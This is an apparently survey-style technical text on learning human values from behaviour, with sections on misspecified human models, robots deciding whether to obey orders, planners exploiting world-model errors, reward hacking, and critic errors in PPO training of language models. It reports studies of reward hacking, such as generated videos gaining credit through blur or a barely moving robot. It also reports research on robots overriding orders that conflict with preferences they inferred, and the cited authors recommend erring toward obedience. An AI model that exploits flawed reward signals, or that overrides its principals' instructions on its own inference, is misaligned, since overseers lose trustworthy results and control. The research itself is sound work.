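The model may be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the model assumes they knew it was closed, the best explanation is that they wanted a walk. The model may also be wrong about what a person can do. If it includes an action that was never available, the person will seem to dislike that action. Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) that this second kind of error can be catastrophic.

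Long-term plans are particularly hard to interpret. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but if a few small errors elsewhere brought it below 99%, a training process that rewards accuracy would pick the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans accept that details such as how the person goes about the task could reveal the goal, but they point out that language models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted text better than models built around it.

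They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish some tedious work and does it on the last. One model assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability to the work mattering less to Alice than the effort it would take. When Alice finished on day nine, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to the near future. It never gave a high probability to Alice not caring about the work. Yet a daily forecast that Alice would wait another day would have been right eight times out of nine.

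Testing predictions in new situations would catch some of these errors. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the person with the boring task would take it, and the model in which they enjoy the task would fail to predict this. But Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, so testing it in more of them would not reveal the error.

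A model that predicts people's choices more accurately can still give a better account of their values. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two assumptions about how people choose between clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people favour the clip that contains more reward. If so, they would prefer a clip of a car speeding towards a wall to one of a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape, because the first car hasn't hit anything yet. The alternative is that people favour the clip with better decisions. The model based on this alternative predicted real people's choices more accurately, and the policies trained with it served people's interests better. But both models assume that people's choices follow their values, apart from noise, so comparing their accuracy didn't test that shared assumption.

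### How errors in the human model affect the inferred reward

If every model of human behaviour is slightly wrong, it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this. Both use the KL divergence between the true human policy $\pi^*$ and the policy $\tilde\pi$ that the learner assumes.

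The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of parameters. This error doesn't depend on unusual demonstrations, since each action in them is the one this human was most likely to take. But the proof relies on a very contrived human, whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

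The encouraging result rules out such people by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. The expected squared error in the reward parameters $\theta$ is then at most proportional to the average divergence:

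$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The constant $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. If $c$ is 1 and the average divergence is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.1, and halving the divergence halves this limit. Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these can be very loose. One example is a task with five actions and rewards between −1 and 1, where the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and the person's is 0.9. The formula gives a limit of 100, but the divergence in such a task can't exceed about 42 anyway.

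Their experiments were more reassuring than the formula. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, or cared too much about immediate rewards. The reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily became more accurate as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour. However, the researchers had to infer only one number in each experiment, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad.

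Skalse and Abate asked which errors are harmless when the reward could be any function. If the person is noisily rational, a learner that gets the amount of noise wrong still ranks every policy correctly. No error is harmless for a learner that assumes perfect rationality. None of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions.

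That analysis counted an inferred reward as either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They could not guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake in the assumed discount factor or environment.

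For example, suppose a reward function gives a reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth 900 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. A learner that assumes 0.9 has no evidence against them and might include them in its estimate. If the person's discount factor is really 0.91, the estimate contains a net penalty of 10 for every visit to the room. When everything else the person cares about is worth around 1, avoiding that room becomes the most important thing in the inferred values. A larger reward and penalty would make the error larger.

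Skalse and Abate also criticise the way Hong and colleagues measure error. If all the rewards are tiny, two reward functions can have nearly identical parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate describe what can go wrong when any reward function is possible, while the experiments allowed only a narrow family in which the worst cases may not arise. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates might avoid some of the problems, but the restriction is safe only if the true reward is among the candidates that remain.

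### When an order contradicts the inferred values

Suppose Maya's household robot has concluded that she wants to quit smoking, but she tells it to fetch cigarettes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should follow such an order. In the paper's model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot treats each order as evidence about the person's preferences and chooses an action based on that evidence. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it expects to earn this way than by obeying.

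If the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its average estimate of their preferences is never worse in expectation than obeying, because obeying is always one of its options. Acting on the estimate is better whenever the person is less than perfectly rational. In the long run, the robot follows only the orders that are best for the person. When the person is more erratic, the robot can improve more on obedience, but it takes longer to learn what they want.

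A robot that acts on its model of a person's preferences can lose its advantage over one that always obeys if the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot choosing among ten actions for a person who cared about ten features of each action. When the robot's model left out some of these features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed too often but still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that engineers should prefer too many features to too few.

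The robot in the simulation could also detect missing features. If a drinks robot's model contains only size and price, which rise together in equal steps from small to medium to large, no weighting of the two makes medium the single best choice. A customer who orders a medium must therefore care about something else, perhaps that only the medium cup has a lid. More generally, a robot that picks the preferences under which an order is most likely should agree with nearly any first order it receives. The simulated robot therefore obeyed its first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone recommended the same action. If they often didn't, it took this as a sign that features were missing and kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

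All of this assumes that people's mistakes are random, but Maya's are not. If she orders cigarettes every day, a robot with this model will infer that she wants them, and the test for missing features may not detect the error. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. Researchers have since built a benchmark for ethical disobedience by robots, *When Robots Say No* (2025).

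*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test for a robot arm that people guide by hand. The arm carried a cup of coffee, and the robot's model covered three things a person might care about: efficient movement, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. For each weighting of the three, the robot estimated how closely the person seemed to be following it. If the estimate was low for every weighting, none of the robot's hypotheses explained what the person was doing.

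Twelve people demonstrated how to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the robot confidently and correctly inferred their goal from ten of the demonstrations. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal its model didn't include, the robot had low confidence in every weighting. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot then became wrongly confident that people were protecting the laptop.

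Bobu and colleagues also tested corrections made while the arm was moving. In one example, a person kept pushing the cup upright, although the robot's model had no feature for the cup's angle. A standard learner treated the pushes as information about distance from the table, and the arm began to swing up and down. With the new method, which mostly ignored the pushes, the arm moved smoothly. In a study with 12 other people, participants reported significantly different amounts of unwanted learning for the two methods, but their ratings of how well the robot had done the task did not differ significantly.

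The robot of Milli and colleagues obeys unexplained instructions, while Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask, or disregard the correction and carry on. These responses are easier to reconcile if we separate following an instruction from learning from it. For example, a robot can hold a cup upright when someone pushes it upright, without concluding anything about tables.

Milli and colleagues favour adding extra features to the robot's model, but Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive model will more easily find a wrong explanation for an instruction it should have flagged. At the extreme, a model that allowed Mindermann and Armstrong's fully rational explanation could account for every instruction perfectly, so neither test would ever detect a problem.

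## What goes wrong when plans are made in a world model and scored by a separate model?

Even an evaluator that has learned the right values can only score the futures that a world model gives it. The racing agent's planner, for example, ran candidate plans through its world model and picked the one with the highest predicted reward. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes planners that repeat this step many times, revising the plans after each round based on their scores. The evaluators in these planners score only the predicted end state, for instance by estimating how many steps remain to the goal.

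One popular planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 plans, keeps the 30 best, samples 300 new plans that resemble them, and does this 30 times. A single decision takes 9,000 predicted futures. Sommer and Schilling trained a network called RP1 to revise the plans instead, and it needs only nine predicted futures. Neither planner checks its predictions against the world until the robot moves.

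### Why a search finds errors

Suppose 300 plans are all truly worth 5, and their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average score will be about 5, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which will be about 7.9. With 9,000 independent plans, the highest score would be about 8.8. Searching more plans makes the highest score more misleading, even though the world model and the evaluator haven't changed.

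The planner can't distinguish errors in the world model from errors in the evaluator. A plan scores too well if the world model predicts a better outcome than would really happen, or if the evaluator overrates that outcome, and the winning plan often benefits from both. In practice, these errors also tend to be systematic. If a taxi's world model predicts that cars can drive through a certain kind of barrier, a thorough search will keep finding routes through those barriers.

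*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) explains why such errors are hard to notice. A code for an impossible scene can look statistically ordinary, and the world model then uses it as the input for its next prediction, so the error grows. In one maze, the predictions matched reality at first, but by step 17 they placed the agent in an area it never visited. Some wrong predictions show states that no action could produce, such as a wall dissolving, and others show states that a different action would have produced. The researchers built a detector that rated wrong predictions as more suspect than right ones up to 80% of the time, but it ignores the action, so it is poorly suited to catching the second kind.

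### Two ways to reverse a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by comparing how two world models rank policies. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if the world behaves as the transition model $T$ predicts. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

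The definition follows the one that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave for reward functions. Two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ are *hackable* if there are two policies such that

$$J_{R}(\pi) > J_{R}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi)$$

For example, a robot arm can grasp a cube carefully or quickly. It earns 10 points for moving the cube to its goal, and loses 2 points for the effort of a careful grasp or 1 point for a quick one. In reality, careful grasps succeed 90% of the time and quick ones 50%. A faulty world model might predict that quick grasps succeed 95% of the time. Or a faulty reward model might subtract 6 points for a careful grasp, perhaps because the people who compared clips disliked slow movements.

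| Dynamics | Reward | Careful grasp | Quick grasp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | True | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | Careful is better |
| Faulty world model | True | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 | Model exploitation |
| Real | Faulty reward model | 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | Reward hacking |

Either fault leads the planner to choose the quick grasp, at a true cost of 3 points.

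Both definitions are *ordinal*, meaning they depend on the order of the policies and not on how far off their estimated values are. A world model that halves the value of every policy is harmless by this standard. The definitions also require only that a reversed pair exists, so they can be met even if a planner never chooses the worse policy of the pair.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The faulty reward must correlate with the true one under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy trained on the faulty reward earns less true reward than the base policy. If the arm's old controller earned 5 points, switching to the quick grasp would count as hacking. If it earned 3, the switch would not count, even though the ranking is still reversed. This definition is more useful to an operator who wants to know whether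 training has done harm.

### Why almost any imperfect world model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on a large enough set of policies, two transition models either rank all the policies identically or reverse at least one pair. A set is large enough if it contains some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small changes in the action probabilities. On such a set, a world model that ranks policies incorrectly must place some worse policy above a better one. Its errors can't be limited to treating policies as equal when one is slightly better. The only exception is a model under which every policy has the same value.

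The proof is based on small changes to a policy. Suppose some change raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction then give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in a neighbourhood of policies, the two values rise and fall together there. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so this agreement extends from the neighbourhood to all policies, and the two models rank all policies identically.

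The theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best, so considering only good policies doesn't help. An earlier theorem about reward functions, by Skalse and colleagues, follows from the same argument.

The results differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect but unhackable substitute always exists, apart from some degenerate cases. World models have no matching guarantee, but the counterexample gives little cause for concern. It consists of three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same, correct order, so no imperfect ranking exists. If a planner chooses from a short list of policies with different true values, a sufficiently accurate world model will rank them all correctly.

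One can rewrite any model exploitation as a reward hack. For each policy in the reversed pair, one counts how often it would take each action in each situation in the real world, giving later visits less weight. The new reward for an action in a situation is the worse policy's count minus the better policy's count, so the worse policy always scores higher. The link is weaker than it may seem, though, because the new reward depends only on the two policies and not on the world model's mistake. It may not resemble any reward that a network would learn from people.

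An error in the reward function can't always be recast as an error in the world model. Suppose an agent can press a red or a green button, and the true reward is 1 for each red press, but a faulty reward function gives 1 for each green press. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing red has a true value of 10, but the faulty function gives it a value of 0. No error in a world model could cause this difference, because the reward depends only on which button the agent presses.

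### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Small reversals may not matter in practice. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, the first policy's value is higher than the second's by more than $\varepsilon$ under one model and lower by more than $\varepsilon$ under the other. In the grasping example, the gaps are 3 and 1.5, so the models are 1-exploitable. An agent can avoid this kind of exploitation by not planning too far ahead.

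Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any situation and action, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the models are not ε-exploitable if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

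The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. It is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the safe horizon $H$ is 11 steps, so a discount factor of 0.9 is safe. With a factor of 0.99, the same error in the world model could allow reversals of almost 50, and no policy's total reward can exceed 100. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which is 10 in this case.

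The formula comes from a known limit on how much a world model's errors can change the value of a single policy. If these errors reverse the ranking of two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction, the errors in the two policies' values add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one exceeds $\varepsilon$. $H$ is the horizon at which the limit reaches $\varepsilon$.

No formula based on $\delta$ alone could allow a longer horizon, but most pairs of models are less dangerous than the worst case. In two examples with a discount factor of 0.9, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's limits were 8.79 and 8.52. A bigger practical problem is that $\delta$ is a maximum over every situation and action. If a world model is always wrong about one kind of missed grasp, its $\delta$ is 1 however accurate it is about everything else, and its safe horizon for an $\varepsilon$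 of 1 is two steps.

### Missed grasps that the world model counts as successes

Sommer and Schilling found an error of this kind in a task where a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it to a goal position, working only from images. They trained a planner, RP1, inside two fixed world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM. The failures with LeWorldModel included grasps that missed the cube, although the world model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. A better search could not have fixed this, because the plans already succeeded in the world model.

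They corrected the world model instead. They ran the trained planner in the environment, recorded 3,600 attempts, mixed these equally with the original expert data, and retrained the world model and then the planner. They did this twice and kept the round that did better in validation.

| World model | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
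| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

An arm that does nothing "solves" 56% of the tasks, so the adjusted score measures how much of the remaining 44 percentage points the planner gains. LeWorldModel made far fewer errors about missed grasps after retraining, but Sommer and Schilling report that the planner can still exploit errors in the model.

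The training data are a likely cause. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Happy Path* that robot recordings are mostly successful demonstrations, and that predictions break down when a grasp is misaligned or an object slips. A model trained on such recordings may learn that reaching for a cup ends with holding it, however the robot reaches.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *World Models Dream of Success*. They took successful demonstrations, altered the actions from a chosen moment, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions. They then retrained existing world models on the results. In one set of simulated tasks, a model trained only on the official data gave success-like values to 80% of known failures, compared with between 30% and 43% for four models retrained with the altered demonstrations. On a physical arm that moved a cup, the number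 fell from 27 of 30 failures to 10 for one retrained model and 12 for another.

A model can also reduce this figure by giving lower values to everything. On another set of tasks, a retrained model gave success-like values to only 2.5% of failures, but it also classed more than 99% of successes as failures. Better predictions of failure did not make the simulated robots more successful either, as they completed about 97% of their tasks with or without the extra training data.

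Xu and colleagues also compared training on altered demonstrations with training on an equal number of new failures by the robot's own policy. The model separated successes from failures much better after training on the altered demonstrations, with an average gap in predicted value of 0.124 compared with 0.014. This seems to conflict with Sommer and Schilling's success in retraining on a planner's own attempts. The results may differ because that planner had searched for plans that scored well in the world model, so its failures were concentrated where the world model was wrong.

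An agent can fail even when its prediction is correct. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot model that both predicts video and chooses actions. In 19 of 20 failures reviewed in ordinary scenes, the model chose the wrong action but correctly predicted what would happen, including the failure itself, such as the arm never releasing a block. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from how the model perceived the scene. Continuing to train it on video prediction raised its success by 8% in altered scenes but made no difference in ordinary ones.

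### When the evaluator is the weaker component

Sommer and Schilling also compared two evaluators, using the same world model and search for both. One measured the straight-line distance between the codes of the predicted state and the goal. The other was a critic trained to estimate the number of steps to the goal. In a task with two rooms joined by a doorway, a place just across the wall from the goal may have a similar code to the goal but be a long walk away. For goals 100 steps away, the cross-entropy method with LeWorldModel succeeded 13% of the time using the distance and 73% using the critic. But on an arm-reaching task the critic did worse, succeeding 88% of the time compared with 99% for the distance.

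A learned evaluator can also reward the wrong videos. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, used reinforcement learning to train models that generate videos of robots doing tasks. The rewards came from two general-purpose video metrics, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The scores barely rose during training and the videos hardly improved. Li and colleagues identified four ways in which bad videos earned undeserved credit:

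- Blur, shadows or obstructions hid physical defects. One such video scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.
- The robot barely moved, which avoided mistakes. One such video scored 2.76 out of 5 for following the instructions.
- The background became simpler and so easier to generate. One such video scored 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality.
- The video appeared to follow the instructions but broke the laws of physics. One such video scored 3 out of 5 for physics.

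The two scores out of 5 are middling, so they are weaker evidence of a fooled metric than the other two scores. The researchers also tested both metrics on 60 clips that automatic labels marked as failures or as impossible to judge, and both gave every clip a positive reward. This is limited evidence against the metrics, because a graded score is rarely exactly zero and training depends on how failures score relative to successes. Stronger evidence comes from a separate AI judge, which reviewed the scores for 180 clips and found only 19% of VideoAlign's and 23% of UnifiedReward-Flex's reasonable.

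Li and colleagues built an evaluator that first describes a video without access to the instructions, which makes it less likely to report what should have happened instead of what did. It separately lists the task's requirements, then compares the description with them. A final rule gives no reward if the task clearly failed or essential evidence is missing, however good the video looks. Adding this rule cut the number of undeserved rewards from 48 of the 60 clips to none. However, the researchers had developed the evaluator on the same clips, and the AI model it ran on was also used to judge its scores.

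### Which prediction errors matter?

A world model doesn't have to be right about everything. According to the principle of *value equivalence*, a learned model can replace the true one in planning if both give the same result in the Bellman equation for the policies and value functions of interest. In the taxi example, the junction was worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. A world model that predicts the wrong next street still gives 4.6 if that street is also worth 4, and it can leave out the advertisements along the road.

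MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with a model focused on value in this way. Value equivalence is limited because it covers only the chosen policies and value functions. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) cites an analysis which found that MuZero's model was accurate on the kind of play it had trained on but generalised poorly to unfamiliar policies. A search can easily lead to such policies.

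Wang and colleagues measured how much it matters which parts of the state a world model gets wrong. In their small grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers described each state. Six mattered to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six were irrelevant, such as the position of a wandering object. The researchers added noise to the true dynamics of one group or the other.

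| Where most of the noise fell | Total prediction error | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.020 | 97% |
| Distractions | 0.151 | 97% |
| Numbers that mattered | 0.152 | 37% |

Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with task success, where −1 would mean that a model with less error always solved more tasks. The correlation was −0.84 for *decision-relevant error*, which counts only errors in the numbers that affect the decision.

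Which details are relevant depends on the task. In a second version, a colour that had been a distraction determined which of two squares was the goal and which the hazard. A model with noise in the colour solved 82% of the new tasks, down from 97% of the original ones. Another model, with noise in a different distraction, still solved 97%, although its total error was slightly higher.

This evidence comes mostly from artificial errors, since only seven of the 55 models had learned from data. Among those seven, neither measure predicted success reliably. One of them, trained without the distractions, had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but solved just 4% of the tasks, because its predictions drifted away from anything in its training data. Average error can also hide a model's failure to predict a rare but crucial event. One model was trained on 12,000 random moves, which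 included so few key pickups that it never learned that the agent carries the key after picking it up. It solved no tasks, although its total error was no higher than that of some models that solved 97%.

The planner in these experiments also had a perfect evaluator, which looked up exact values and ignored the distractions. A learned reward model might not ignore them, so which prediction errors matter depends partly on the evaluator's own mistakes. If the reward model has learned to associate a tidy background with success, errors in predicting the background affect which plan scores highest. Wang and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest that everything the planner reads should count as relevant.

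### When a new world model lacks the old concepts

An evaluator can also fail because the world model has changed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its world model while its goals still refer to things in the old one. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model.

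Programmers could avoid the problem by defining goals in terms of sensor readings, which exist under any world model, but De Blanc rejects this because the agent might manipulate the readings. De Blanc instead proposes a translation $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. To find $\phi$, a program looks for translations in both directions such that translating a state into the other model, predicting there and translating back gives almost the same result as predicting directly. The program measures the mismatch by KL divergence.

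De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. As one would hope, the right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other square had 0.

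If the agent's goal had been to stand on the third square from the left, the same translation would have given the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new third square about 0.5. That may be wrong if the programmers chose the third square because it has a power socket. The translation depends only on how the two models make predictions, not on why the programmers wanted the agent to stand there. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

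The crisis may go unnoticed when the components are learned. A utility function defined over atoms gives no value when there are no atoms, but a neural network outputs a score for any list of numbers of the right length. Sommer and Schilling prove that changing the world model can reverse the evaluator's ranking even when the new model is perfectly accurate. Suppose the current state has the code (0, 0) and two goals have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new model that multiplies the first number in every code by 10 can predict the world exactly as well as the old one, but it places the first goal ten times as far away as the second. Multiplying the second number instead makes the second goal the more distant one. An evaluator that uses straight-line distance would therefore prefer different goals under two equally accurate models.

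Sommer and Schilling train a separate critic for each world model. When they retrained a world model on the planner's failures, they also penalised it for changing the codes of images. This penalty should help when the new model is only a small correction of the old one. After a larger change, engineers could run the original clips through the new model and retrain the preference model on the same human answers. This works only if the new codes still contain what people cared about. If a racing agent's new world model no longer distinguishes grass from track, a preference model trained on its codes can't learn that people want the car to stay off the grass.

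## Why do critics misjudge the actors they train?

A critic estimates the reward that one particular policy will collect, so it can become outdated as training changes that policy, even if the world model stays the same. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that before reinforcement learning, 5.0% of a 35-billion-parameter language model's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% late in training. A critic trained only on the early answers would learn that long answers usually fail, and would undervalue them as the model improved.

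Shen and colleagues instead pretrained their critic on answers from models of different strengths. The critic predicted rewards more accurately early in training and the actor learned faster, although the amount of pretraining data also differed. They also gave the critic five times the actor's learning rate, but the best ratio between the two rates varies. *T1* (2026) reports that, in test runs on a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 lifted the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11. A perfect critic scores 1 on this measure and a constant guess scores 0.

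### How a wrong estimate reaches the actor

A critic affects the actor through the advantage, the amount by which things went better or worse than the critic estimated. PPO usually computes advantages by *generalised advantage estimation*, which starts from the surprise at each step, $\delta_t$, and adds up the surprises from that step onwards:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

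The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the later surprises count. Suppose a language model solves a maths problem in four steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no discounting. The critic's estimates before the four steps are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and the answer is correct. If $\lambda$ is 0, each step's advantage is the change in the estimate, so the advantages are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. If $\lambda$ is 1, the estimates in between cancel out and each advantage is the final reward minus the current estimate, so the advantages are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

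When $\lambda$ is 1, a critic that overrates a situation by 0.4 lowers the advantage of whatever the actor does there by 0.4. If the true chance of success is 0.5 and the critic estimates 0.9, a success gets an advantage of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and a failure gets −0.9 instead of −0.5. These errors cancel out over many samples because they shift the advantages of all possible next tokens equally. But Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that the errors may not cancel in a batch of limited size.

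When $\lambda$ is below 1, some of the critic's errors never cancel. If the critic's estimate always jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 after a useless step, a $\lambda$ of 0 gives that step an advantage of 0.4 every time. Engineers still use values below 1 because lower values reduce the effect of luck in the rest of the answer.

Historically, the best-known error in value estimates was overestimation. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, learns a value for each action and updates it using the highest value available in the next situation. Using the highest value favours estimates that are too high, as happens when a planner picks the highest-scoring plan. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proved that if $m$ actions are equally good, and their estimated values are right on average but have a mean squared error of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$.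 In some Atari games, an agent's estimates rose far above the rewards it collected, and its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another, though *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the usual version for neural networks only partly fixes the problem. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) found the same bias in actor-critic methods and introduced TD3, which uses the lower of two critics' estimates.

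Language-model critics usually learn from the rewards that the model's own answers received, without taking a maximum, so they are less prone to overestimation. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with two critics and found that averaging the critics' estimates worked better than taking the lower one. They concluded that overestimation is not a dominant problem in this setting.

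### Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model

Engineers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both networks read text and output a score. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) showed that this can ruin training on long chains of reasoning. A reward model is trained only on complete answers, so it tends to give lower scores to text that is further from complete. A critic should instead forecast the score that the complete answer will receive.

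Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success at every point in its answers, but the copied critic outputs 0.1 near the start, 0.3 in the middle and 0.5 at the end. With a $\lambda$ of 1, the average advantage is 0.4 near the start, 0.2 in the middle and 0 at the end, although no part of the answer deserves credit. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their runs, where the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They blame the undeserved credit for early tokens, because the program that checked the answers was unlikely to favour short ones. Neither problem occurred when they first trained the critic on answers from the starting model.

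They also found a fault in how the critic learned during training. PPO commonly uses a $\lambda$ of 0.95 to compute both the critic's targets and the actor's advantages. The final reward then loses 5% of its influence with each token back from the end, so only 0.6% is left after 100 tokens. Yuan and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 1 for the critic and kept 0.95 for the actor. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 5.6% with ordinary PPO, 29.4% with a pretrained critic, and 41.9% with a pretrained critic and the new $\lambda$.

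### Value flattening

Even a well-prepared critic can fail to track how the chance of success changes within an answer. To estimate the true value of a partial answer, Li and colleagues had the same model complete it at least 128 times and counted how often it succeeded. They did this at 19 points in each of 64 answers. The chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimates stayed comparatively flat and sometimes moved the wrong way. They call this *value flattening*, and it also appeared in a simple maze game, where it became worse as the maze grew.

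A critic is much less useful if its estimate stays the same throughout an answer. If the estimate is 0.6 throughout a successful answer and $\lambda$ is 1, every token gets an advantage of 0.4, whether or not it was part of the crucial step.

Part of the explanation lies in the critic's loss. With a single reward $R$ at the end and a $\lambda$ of 1, the critic's target is $R$ at every position in the answer. Let $v_t$ be its estimate at position $t$, and $\bar v$ the average of its estimates. Each error splits into two parts, $v_t - R = (\bar v - R) + (v_t - \bar v)$. When we square this and average over the positions, the cross term disappears because the deviations from the average add up to zero:

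$$\text{average loss} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v)$$

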